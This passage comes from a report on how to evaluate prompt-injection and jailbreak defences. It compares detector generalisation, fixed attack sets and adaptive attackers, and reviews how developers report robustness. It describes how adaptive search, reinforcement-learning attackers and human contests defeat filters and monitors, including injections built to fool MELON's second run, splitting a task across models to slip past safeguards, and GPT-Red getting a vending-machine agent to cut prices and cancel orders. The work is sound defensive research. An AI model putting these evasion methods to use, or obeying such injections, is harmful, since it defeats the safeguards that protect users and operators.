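| Random forest (word counts) | 61.8% | 39.6% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 97.0% | 47.1% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 97.8% | 53.3% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 98.0% | 68.8% |

DeBERTa's recall held up well, but its precision fell so far that nearly half its alarms on the new datasets were false. Attacks made up 3.5% of the new texts, compared with 16% of the familiar ones, and rarer attacks lower precision even if the detector makes mistakes at the same rate. The lower share of attacks alone would have reduced precision to about 89%. The rest of the fall came from a rise in the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts flagged, from about 0.4% to 2.9%.

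Some of these small classifiers did as well on the new datasets as much larger guardrails. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that public datasets may represent real attacks well enough for small classifiers to suffice, or may be too narrow to show what larger guardrails can do. Fomin's results make the first explanation harder to believe.

Detectors trained on only one source of attacks do much worse on new sources. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, using the forbidden questions from Shen and colleagues and a set of ordinary instructions. Its accuracy was 99.4% on unseen texts from those two sources, but it caught only 15.2% of AdvBench and 7.5% of HarmBench. Fomin's classifier, trained on 16 other sources, did far better on both with the same model, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

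*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's evaluation of its own detector, also used LODO. The detector did much worse on ilion-bench than its average across 16 public benchmarks, which Goehausen and Sousa attribute to that set's unusual role-playing format. They also check whether a detector's scores rise with text length, since a detector can do well on some datasets just by flagging long inputs.

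Even when a test uses attacks from a new source, a detector can sometimes pick them out just by recognising the harmless texts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one family of attacks at a time, and its detector caught an average of 99.98% of the left-out attacks with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts came from the same collection in training and testing, so a detector that recognised this collection and flagged everything else would have scored just as well.

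### Checking a detector someone else trained

Most organisations download a finished detector and can't retrain it for LODO. They can still test it on several sources and find out what it was trained on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, did this with fifteen detectors and three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in material such as emails and tables, while AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents using tools. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The table shows the share of injections that each of five detectors caught.

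| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard scored best on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth of the fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None contained the attack strings that Liu used in the test, but they came from the same generator as the test inputs and had the same form.

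The form of the input affected detection more than the wording of the attack. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacker instructions, as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench tool responses, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the responses containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training sources, but its developers had trained it on injections in documents and tool responses.

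The false-alarm rate also depends on the source. At its usual threshold, a popular detector from ProtectAI flagged 4.2% of the harmless texts in Fomin's collection, 30.1% of harmless tool responses in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. Results from Le and colleagues imply a rate of about 17% on 770 harmless messages to public service chatbots in Singapore, chosen partly because some resembled attacks. The bookshop should therefore run any detector on its own customers' messages before relying on a published false-alarm rate.

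A very low score on a new source can also mean that the test doesn't match the detector's purpose. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect score on a test set that overlaps with public data but scored zero on JailbreakBench, and concludes that the detector had memorised the public data. But JailbreakBench lists plain harmful requests, and the detector is meant to find prompt injections. Fomin found that the detector caught every attempt to extract a password but none of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

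### When the labels are wrong

Some apparent detector errors are label errors. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by a security company, describes Mosscap as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and harmless messages. Fomin counts every Mosscap message as malicious. HiddenLayer gives no figures, so its review can help locate label errors but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

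If HiddenLayer is right, Fomin's results for Mosscap need reinterpreting. If a fifth of the Mosscap messages are harmless, such as a player saying hello, a perfect detector would flag only the other 80%, close to the 79.4% that Fomin measured under LODO. With Mosscap in the training data, the classifier flagged 99.5%, which would mean it had learned to flag harmless messages because they came from Mosscap.

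Labels can also reflect different definitions of an attack. HiddenLayer says the malicious prompts in deepset, a small public set, mostly try to provoke politically biased answers, and Fomin's description of the set also mentions political bias. Biswas inspected BIPIA and found that many of its attacks are ordinary instructions, such as a request to recommend a book. Detectors gave the full set of BIPIA attacks about the same scores as harmless documents, and Biswas dropped the ordinary instructions from the study. But a hidden instruction that diverts an assistant from the user's task is still an injection, even if following it would be harmless. Liu kept such instructions in the test, and nearly every detector missed most of them.

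*Protect* (2025) reports that a manual audit found many labels in its collected safety data depended on keywords instead of context. A detector that learns the same keywords will match those labels and score well, even when the labels are wrong. Goehausen and Sousa search for identical or nearly identical prompts that different datasets label differently, which takes little effort and finds some of these errors. A tester should also read a random sample of examples from each source without seeing their labels or origins.

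### What LODO cannot test

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing measures how a detector performs on data from a new source, but it does not include an attacker who keeps rewriting a message until the detector misses it. A detector could perform equally well on every public dataset and still fail against that attacker.

LODO also understates the problem when sources share material or methods, because related sources remain in the training data when one is left out. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Fomin also found that 10.5% of texts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of these texts were harmless, and removing them would probably widen the gap between cross-validation and LODO. Testers should remove texts duplicated across datasets and leave out related sources as a group.

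## Checking fixed attack sets against attackers who adapt

A fixed attack set, however varied its sources, does not represent an attacker who reads a refusal and tries something else. To measure how much difference such an attacker makes, Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences with methods adjusted to each one.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections, and most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

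- Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to find changes to a prompt that make the wanted reply more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for prompts that come closer to success.
- Search keeps a pool of promising prompts and has a language model write variations on them.
- Human red-teaming relies on people, in this case more than 500 entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

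All four attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the system's responses, selects the most promising prompts and updates its approach before the next round. In the search attack, a separate model graded each response from 1 to 10, because a verdict of "failed" doesn't show how close an attempt came.

The researchers did not run every attack on every defence. They chose the ones they expected to work best.

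| Type of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off parts of the input, repeats the user's request or adds protective wording | 95% or more on Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% on Meta SecAlign, 100% on StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | A separate detector blocks suspicious text | 90% to 94% on Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% on PIGuard |
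| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95% on MELON; over 80% on Data Sentinel, about the same as with no defence |

The MELON defence runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to an injection. A search attack that used no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacker model a description of MELON, it soon wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. An attack set collected before MELON existed would not contain attacks designed around the second run.

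The automated attackers had information that few real attackers would have. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the search attacker saw the detectors' confidence scores. Security researchers deliberately assume this kind of access, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the details leak. The contest entrants had much less information and did not know whether a defence was in place, but they still broke every challenge.

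The rates above 90% also depend on the model behind the defence. The figures for the four filters, for example, come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini behind the same filters or other add-on defences, search still succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

### From 0% to 75% on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which simulates agents using tools, comes with fixed attack templates, and developers of several of the 12 defences had tested against them. Nasr and colleagues compared one standard template with the search attack on 80 AgentDojo test cases, allowing the search attack up to 800 queries per case. The table shows the results for four models with no added defence.

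| Model | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist template injections. The training seems to have cut successful template attacks by six-sevenths. Against attackers who searched for a working injection, it reduced the success rate only from 100% to 96%, although it raised the median number of queries an attacker needed from 14 to 37.

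Some of the gap between the two columns arises because the template is a single wording, while the search could try hundreds. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on an automated attacker, separated the effect of feedback from the number of attempts. It gave the same attacker model the same number of queries, either as independent attempts or with the result of each query shown before the attacker wrote the next. The attacker succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Adapting therefore helps beyond allowing more attempts, at least for the chat tasks in that experiment.

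A fixed template that never succeeds also can't help a developer choose between defences. The template had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, both with no added defence and with each of the seven defences the researchers tried. Under search, the success rate was 47% with Spotlighting and 75% with PromptGuard, and it was also 75% with no added defence.

### People against automated search

The contest and the search attack were both run on 29 scenarios. Each scenario paired an AgentDojo task with a model and, in most cases, a defence. Every scenario was beaten by at least one person, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%). Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on about 75%.

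These figures reflect very different amounts of effort. The 100% counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search had only one run per scenario. Its results vary a lot from run to run, so Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would do much better. The comparison with an individual is fairer, but 75% and 69% differ by only about two scenarios. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the search beat two. People also chose how long to spend on each scenario. The contest therefore shows that a crowd found attacks that one search run missed, but not that a typical contestant is better than the search.

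The contest's organisers also ran the same task with and without each of five defences on six models. Puzzlingly, in 17 of the 30 pairs, a higher share of attempts succeeded with the defence than without it. For example, 9.3% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with no defence, compared with 23.8% when PromptGuard was filtering the input.

PromptGuard can only block text, so it cannot have made any particular attack more likely to work. Unless the pattern is due to chance, the attempts must have differed. Nasr and colleagues do not explain it, but one possible cause is the $200 prize that each challenge offered for the shortest successful prompt. Anyone who found a working attack had a reason to send shorter and shorter versions of it, and every version that worked added to the success rate. Contestants may also have reused an attack from one version of the task on the other, and beginners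 may have given up sooner on the defended one. The organisers of LLMail-Inject warned against comparing defences by success per attempt, and these results support that warning even when the task and the model are the same.

### The model an attack was written against

When a tester replays attacks from a contest, the strength of the model each attack first beat can matter as much as who wrote the attack. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena, replayed them on every model in the contest, and sorted the results by the model each attack had first beaten.

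| Attacks first beat | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least half | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked widely on the others, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that other models share.

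The choice of target behaviours may also explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it. Contestants broke Opus on only 13 of the 37 main behaviours. If those were the easiest to attack, attacks aimed at them would do well on any model. The Qwen attacks cover many behaviours that nobody achieved on Opus, which would lower their success rate there. But if the 276 Qwen attacks were spread evenly over the 41 scenarios, nearly 90 of them targeted the 13 behaviours on which Opus did fail, and none of those worked either. A cleaner comparison would use only behaviours that contestants had achieved on both models.

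The figures for Opus attacks are also imprecise. With 44 attacks, the margin of error is up to 15 percentage points even if the attacks are independent, and several probably share an author or a template. Each attack ran only once on each model. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked on, so a single failure on a new model does not prove the attack cannot work there.

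Most of the attacks in the set came from weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL together supplied 935 of the 2,679, while Opus supplied fewer than 2%. A set with more attacks from robust models would have produced higher success rates on every target. Likewise, the bookshop cannot interpret Chloe's 35% without knowing how well protected the older chatbot was. If it gave away endings to almost anyone, her 200 attacks may include few that would be hard for a better-protected chatbot to resist.

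### How attacks age

In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported replaying a set of the Arena attacks, which date from late 2025, on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6. None worked, though the judge wrongly counted one as a success. OpenAI had kept these attacks out of the model's training, so memorising them does not explain the result. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against many new injections from its automated attacker, GPT-Red. When GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks for a copy of the Arena scenarios, it still succeeded a little under 4% of the time.

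Both figures are low. The replay shows that GPT-5.6 resists attacks people wrote against its predecessors and their rivals, but the 4% figure shows that working attacks still exist in the same scenarios. That figure may understate the risk from other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red's methods in particular. It may also overstate the risk in the finished product, because the test left out the product's filters and other safeguards.

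In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) also tested a model with both fixed and live attacks. They trained GPT-5 Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule that gives an operator's instructions priority over a user's, and a user's over text from tools. In a typical task, the operator tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker tries to get it. An attacker model wrote new attacks throughout training.

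The retrained model did better on a fixed set of attacks that people had written earlier. On a separate fixed set of agent injections, the attack success rate fell from 56% to zero. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the original and retrained models live. In some tests, they added a monitor, a second copy of the retrained model that checked each reply for violations.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
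|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Retrained model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped, since people made more attempts per task on the retrained model but succeeded about a third as often. They had a reason to keep trying because everyone who beat the same system on the same type of task split a bounty, usually $510. A hard task with few winners paid each winner more, and nobody gained by telling others about a working attack.

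The 11.7% is not directly comparable with the zero on agent injections, because the tasks differ. But the fixed set could not show further progress once the rate reached zero, while the live test still could. The 11.7% is also a success rate for individual attackers. The 31 successes across 19 types of task could be concentrated in a few types or include at least one in every type. An operator worried about a crowd of attackers would need to know how the successes were distributed.

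On fixed attack sets, adding safeguards like the monitor to the retrained model brought little benefit and sometimes made it less robust. But the monitor appeared to help against live attackers, who succeeded on 31 tasks without it and 19 with it. That difference could be due to chance, but a second experiment supports it. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the retrained system, the attacker's success rate kept rising, but more slowly with the monitor in place.

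### Does a fixed set at least get the order right?

A tester choosing between two models only needs to know which is safer, not the exact success rate of attacks on each. A fixed set could still rank the models correctly even if it understates every success rate.

The ranking of models by robustness has held up fairly well when attackers adapt. The four undefended models on AgentDojo kept their order under search, except that Gemini and Llama tied at 100%. In the Arena, the Claude models were the most robust against both live and replayed attacks, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, and the open-weight and Nova models were generally weaker. Guo and colleagues' retrained model was more robust than the original in live tests and on most fixed sets. On a fixed set of Gandalf password attacks, however, both scored 99% robustness when the protecting instruction had the highest priority.

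Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main exception. It was the weakest model in live attempts but the third weakest in the replay. The mix of tasks may be part of the reason. Live attempts on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when the agent operated a computer through screenshots, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Only 230 of the 2,679 replayed attacks, or 9%, involved screenshots, so the replay gave little weight to the tasks where Gemini was weaker. Even without the screenshot tasks, Gemini would have had the highest live success rate, so something else must have contributed.

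Defences are harder to rank than models. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on 13 datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. Their fixed attack combines several well-known injection tricks. Their adaptive attack starts by rewriting the injection in ten styles, for instance as an author's note. An attacker model then makes the text less conspicuous if the defence detects it, or more forceful if the target model doesn't follow it. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

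| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Score on normal tasks, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 74% |

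PISanitizer looks like the best choice against the fixed attack because it stops nearly every attempt without hurting performance on normal tasks. Under the adaptive attack, it drops from second place to sixth. Attention Tracker ranks first under both attacks, but only because it blocks so much harmless text that the system becomes nearly useless.

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the eight defences, the correlation between the fixed and adaptive columns is about 0.75, or about 0.62 without Attention Tracker. On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues tested each model with no added defence and with seven different ones. The correlation between the template and search results is about 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.39 for Llama 3.3 and 0.32 for Meta SecAlign. It cannot be calculated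 for GPT-5 Mini, because every system scored zero on the template. With eight systems in each comparison, these figures are rough, but they give little reason to rely on a fixed set when choosing between defences.

Defences may change rank more than models do because developers often design them against a known family of attacks, whereas a general-purpose model is less closely fitted to any one attack set. Nasr and colleagues remark that a defence that stops nearly every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easier ones to defeat. In their own AgentDojo results, however, PIGuard almost never failed against the template and was also the most resistant defence under search on three of the four models.

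The choice of fixed set can also change how defences rank. In Geng and colleagues' tests, PISanitizer cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attack template from 42% to 7%, but on WASP, a benchmark of poisoned web pages, attacks succeeded 38% of the time with PISanitizer and 37% without it. PromptGuard blocked every attack in three older benchmarks but let through about a quarter of the fixed attacks on the 13 new datasets. Another test inserted false information, with no instruction, to make an assistant give a wrong answer. This attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence. It still succeeded at least two-thirds of the time against five of the eight defences, because it contained no command for them to detect.

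### Whether automated attackers now match skilled people

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that skilled people were still often more successful than automated attacks. By mid-2026, there was strong evidence that the best automated attacker had overtaken the average human contestant. Wallace and colleagues took Arena scenarios and replaced the human-written text with new attacks that models wrote against GPT-5.1. With a single attack and no feedback, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers. When it could see the target's replies, it did better than they did, and GPT-Red did better still.

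OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5, by having it attack a changing group of models while they learned to resist it. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. After training against nine different defenders, it found attacks that suited each one and often failed on the others. Results from a saved collection of GPT-Red's attacks would therefore depend on which models the attacks were written for, as they do with the Arena's attacks.

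GPT-Red also successfully attacked a system in real use, an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

These results contradict the earlier finding less than they seem to. The human figure in the *GPT-Red* comparison is an average, whereas the 100% that Nasr and colleagues reported takes the best result from hundreds of people on each scenario. GPT-Red also had a purpose-built tool for querying its target, and in training it often saw how likely the target had been to produce each word, which no contestant could see. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate. The evidence supports using a strong automated attacker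 to search a known scenario thoroughly, but it gives less support for replacing people with one when deciding which scenarios to worry about.

Few testers have an attacker this good. Training GPT-Red took OpenAI about as much computing power as a major stage of training its production models. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) gives this computing requirement as a reason to look for methods that need less, and notes that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on others. Its system, PIMiner, is meant to close the gap between search methods and trained attackers.

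An adaptive test with a weak attacker can be as misleading as a fixed set. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran four automated jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target model. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often. Success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. A tester who keeps the same attacker model for years may see success rates fall simply because the targets have become more capable. The researchers predict that human attackers will become less effective for the same reason. Their forecast represents each person by a fixed MMLU-Pro score, a crude measure of skill at manipulation, and leaves out people who use AI to help them.

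An adaptive test can also stop too soon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model sent ten prompts per round to a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets. After 25 rounds, none of the protected versions had been fully compromised. When the attacks continued, every defence that relied on a model broke, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277, usually after a long run in which nearly all attacks had failed.

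The only defence that survived 500 rounds was a rule that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. But the test looked for leaks by searching replies for the same text, so a secret spelled backwards, as in Gandalf, could get past the rule and still not count as a leak. Swept AI, the company behind the study, also sells tools for checking such defences. The result is good evidence that short tests miss weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that the rule is secure.

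### What a fixed set can still show

Fixed sets remain useful because adaptive tests can require far more queries. Running one template on the 80 AgentDojo cases takes 80 tests. An adaptive search with up to 800 queries per case could take 64,000 queries, although most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A small team can run a fixed set after every change to its product and save the long search for major releases.

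For regression testing, a fixed attack set's repeatability matters more than realism, because a small rise in an adaptive attacker's success rate may come from a lucky search rather than a weaker model.

A high success rate on a fixed set is strong evidence of weakness, provided that the judge is sound and the attacks aim at something the operator wants to prevent. In all 32 combinations of model and defence that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, search succeeded more often than a well-known attack template. If a system fails on 35% of cases with that template, no search is needed to show that it is vulnerable. A rate near zero is harder to interpret, because systems that scored 0% on the template in the same tests had success rates of 47% to 89% under search.

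A fixed attack sometimes succeeds more often than an adaptive one. This happened with Geng and colleagues' adaptive attack against DataFilter on four of the 13 datasets they used. An automated attacker can miss a simple attack that would have worked. The method in *AutoPI* (2026) can avoid this by trying a benchmark's fixed injection first and then searching for attacks that differ substantially from one another.

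Suppose the bookshop retrains its chatbot until all 200 of Chloe's attacks fail. If an update later lets 15 of them through, the shop learns within minutes that something has gone wrong, and it has 15 examples to investigate. Before the update, the shop could conclude only that those 200 attacks no longer worked.

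## Combining sources and reporting where the attacks came from

The bookshop can use its 200 replayed attacks to detect a bad update, but it needs other attacks to decide whether a new assistant is safe to launch. Large AI companies face the same problem and now report several kinds of test together, usually in a system card, a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

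### What developers reported in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers several prompt injection tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses more than one source of attacks. The table compares three of Anthropic's tests with one of Reflection's.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Success without added protection | Success with it | Can outsiders repeat it? |
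|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, contest benchmark | 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan contests in the first half of 2026 | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested | Only through Gray Swan |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios | Only through Gray Swan |
| Fable 5.1, browser | Attacks developed on the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% | No |
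| Beam | One template from the public AgentDojo benchmark | 1 per case | 3.1% | 0.3% | Yes |

In the coding test, added filters cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters. But an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. The zero success rate in the browser test is also less conclusive than it looks, because nobody had revised those attacks to get past the new safeguards.

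The choice of attacks changes which Claude model looks safer. Anthropic used two versions of Shade, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Test, without injection filters | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest benchmark, 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Older Shade, per attempt | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Stronger Shade, per attempt | 56.9% | 90.9% |

A separate safeguard explains much of this. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the older Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, so the 9.3% mostly reflects that model. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filters had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so those 369 are not a random sample. An operator who buys Fable 5.1 gets both models, so the combined rate is the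 relevant one.

Updating a test set can make the same model look less robust. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's contest benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun letting filters pass requests to older models during the test, but it found no sign that this made attacks easier on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the more likely cause of the increase. A buyer who compared Opus 5's July rate with Fable 5.1's September rate would see a drop from 2.0% to 1.0%, but on the September version of the benchmark the drop was from 4.8% to 1.0%.

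Anthropic no longer reports this benchmark for models that contestants attacked in the recent rounds, since attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but every published rate now measures how well attacks developed against other models transfer. The comparison with other companies' models is rougher because, as Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested those models through public services, which may include extra safeguards. Among them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

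Reflection states the limits of its fixed-template test unusually clearly. It warns that a rate of 0.00% means only that no attack succeeded in those test cases, and that the test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Outsiders can check the result because Reflection released the model's weights, named the template and printed the protective instruction in full. Shade also attacked Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injection attempts rarely worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on Claude models, so it may have been less effective against other companies' models.

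Two other Reflection tests show that a fixed test can hide differences between models. In both, a malicious user tries to get an agent to do something harmful. When 13 models had to continue a prewritten conversation, eight never complied. Those eight complied between 4.4% and 37.0% of the time when an attacker model adapted its requests over up to 15 turns. The second test also used a stricter judge, which may account for some of the increase but not for the wide spread among them.

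OpenAI relies partly on its own attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and its indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. These rates may not hold for an attacker that GPT-5.6 has not trained against. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, and prompt injection. This separation is useful because success rates can rise sharply when an attacker persists. VentureBeat cites an outside evaluation of the earlier GPT-5.2 in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figure.

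### Which attacks suit which purpose

A tester can avoid many of these problems by deciding what the result is for before choosing the attacks.

| Purpose | Attacks to use | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | A fixed set that includes every attack that has worked before | Which attacks have started to work again |
| Comparison of models | The same recent attacks on every model, none developed against just one of them, plus one adaptive attacker with equal attempts | The difference between models, with its margin of error |
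| Launch decision | Recent attacks and an adaptive search against the whole product, with its safeguards on | Which harmful goals the attackers reached, and at what effort |
| Detector training | Several sources, with harmless texts in the same formats | Recall and false alarms on sources left out of training |
| Claim of resistance to skilled attackers | Live attacks by experts and strong software, with full knowledge of the defence | The best attack found, with the hours and queries spent |

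Readers often mistake a regression result for a broader claim. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Blocking that technique mattered because it had led the US government to impose export controls on the models. But the 99% figure does not measure how often other techniques succeed.

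For a launch decision, the tester must also decide what counts as the attacker's own work. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 write working attacks on known software flaws. It never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, testers split a task into harmless-looking pieces, had Fable 5.1 do some of them, and used a weaker model for the rest. Anthropic does not count these sessions as failures of its safeguards, because its policy allows each separate request, and it expects weaker models could do as well unaided. A developer worried about attackers who combine models would still want the report to include the four sessions and a test of whether the weaker model could have done as well alone.

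Claims about skilled attackers need a record of who searched for attacks and for how long. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack several versions of Anthropic's filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions. The researchers counted a technique as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, then divided the count by the number of queries. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries to an older version and 2 in 226,000 queries to a newer one, about half the rate.

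The newer version may well be better, but these counts are too small to establish it. If both versions were equally strong and each discovery were independent, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about a quarter of the time. For a third version, designed to be cheaper, the result depended heavily on who was searching. No bounty participant found a technique that drew nearly fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

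### An email assistant tested four ways

Suppose the bookshop wants an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies. The shop worries that strangers will send emails that make the assistant misbehave, so it lists 20 harmful goals, such as forwarding another customer's address, approving a false refund or deleting a complaint. After each attack, the same program checks what the assistant did. All numbers here are invented.

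Ben runs a framework scan that combines the 20 goals with 5 templates and 12 encodings to produce 1,200 emails. Anna collects 500 injections from academic sets, drops those that need tools the assistant lacks, merges near-duplicates, and keeps 60 wordings, three for each goal. Chloe obtains successful attacks from a contest that ended a month ago. She merges near-duplicates and adapts the remaining 120 to the shop's goals, six for each. A fourth tester, David, gives an attacker model 100 attempts at each goal and shows it what the assistant did after each one.

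| Test | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt | Goals reached, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework scan | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Curated set | 60 | 3 | 5% | 3 |
| Recent contest attacks | 120 | 18 | 15% | 7 |
| Adaptive search | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% | 14 |

The shop's manager asks for one number. Averaging the four success rates gives about 6%. If David reports the share of goals he reached (70%) instead of his rate per attempt, the average becomes 23%. Pooling all the attempts gives 117 successes in 3,380, or 3.5%, which depends heavily on how many emails each tester sent. None of these averages is the success rate of any attacker the shop might face.

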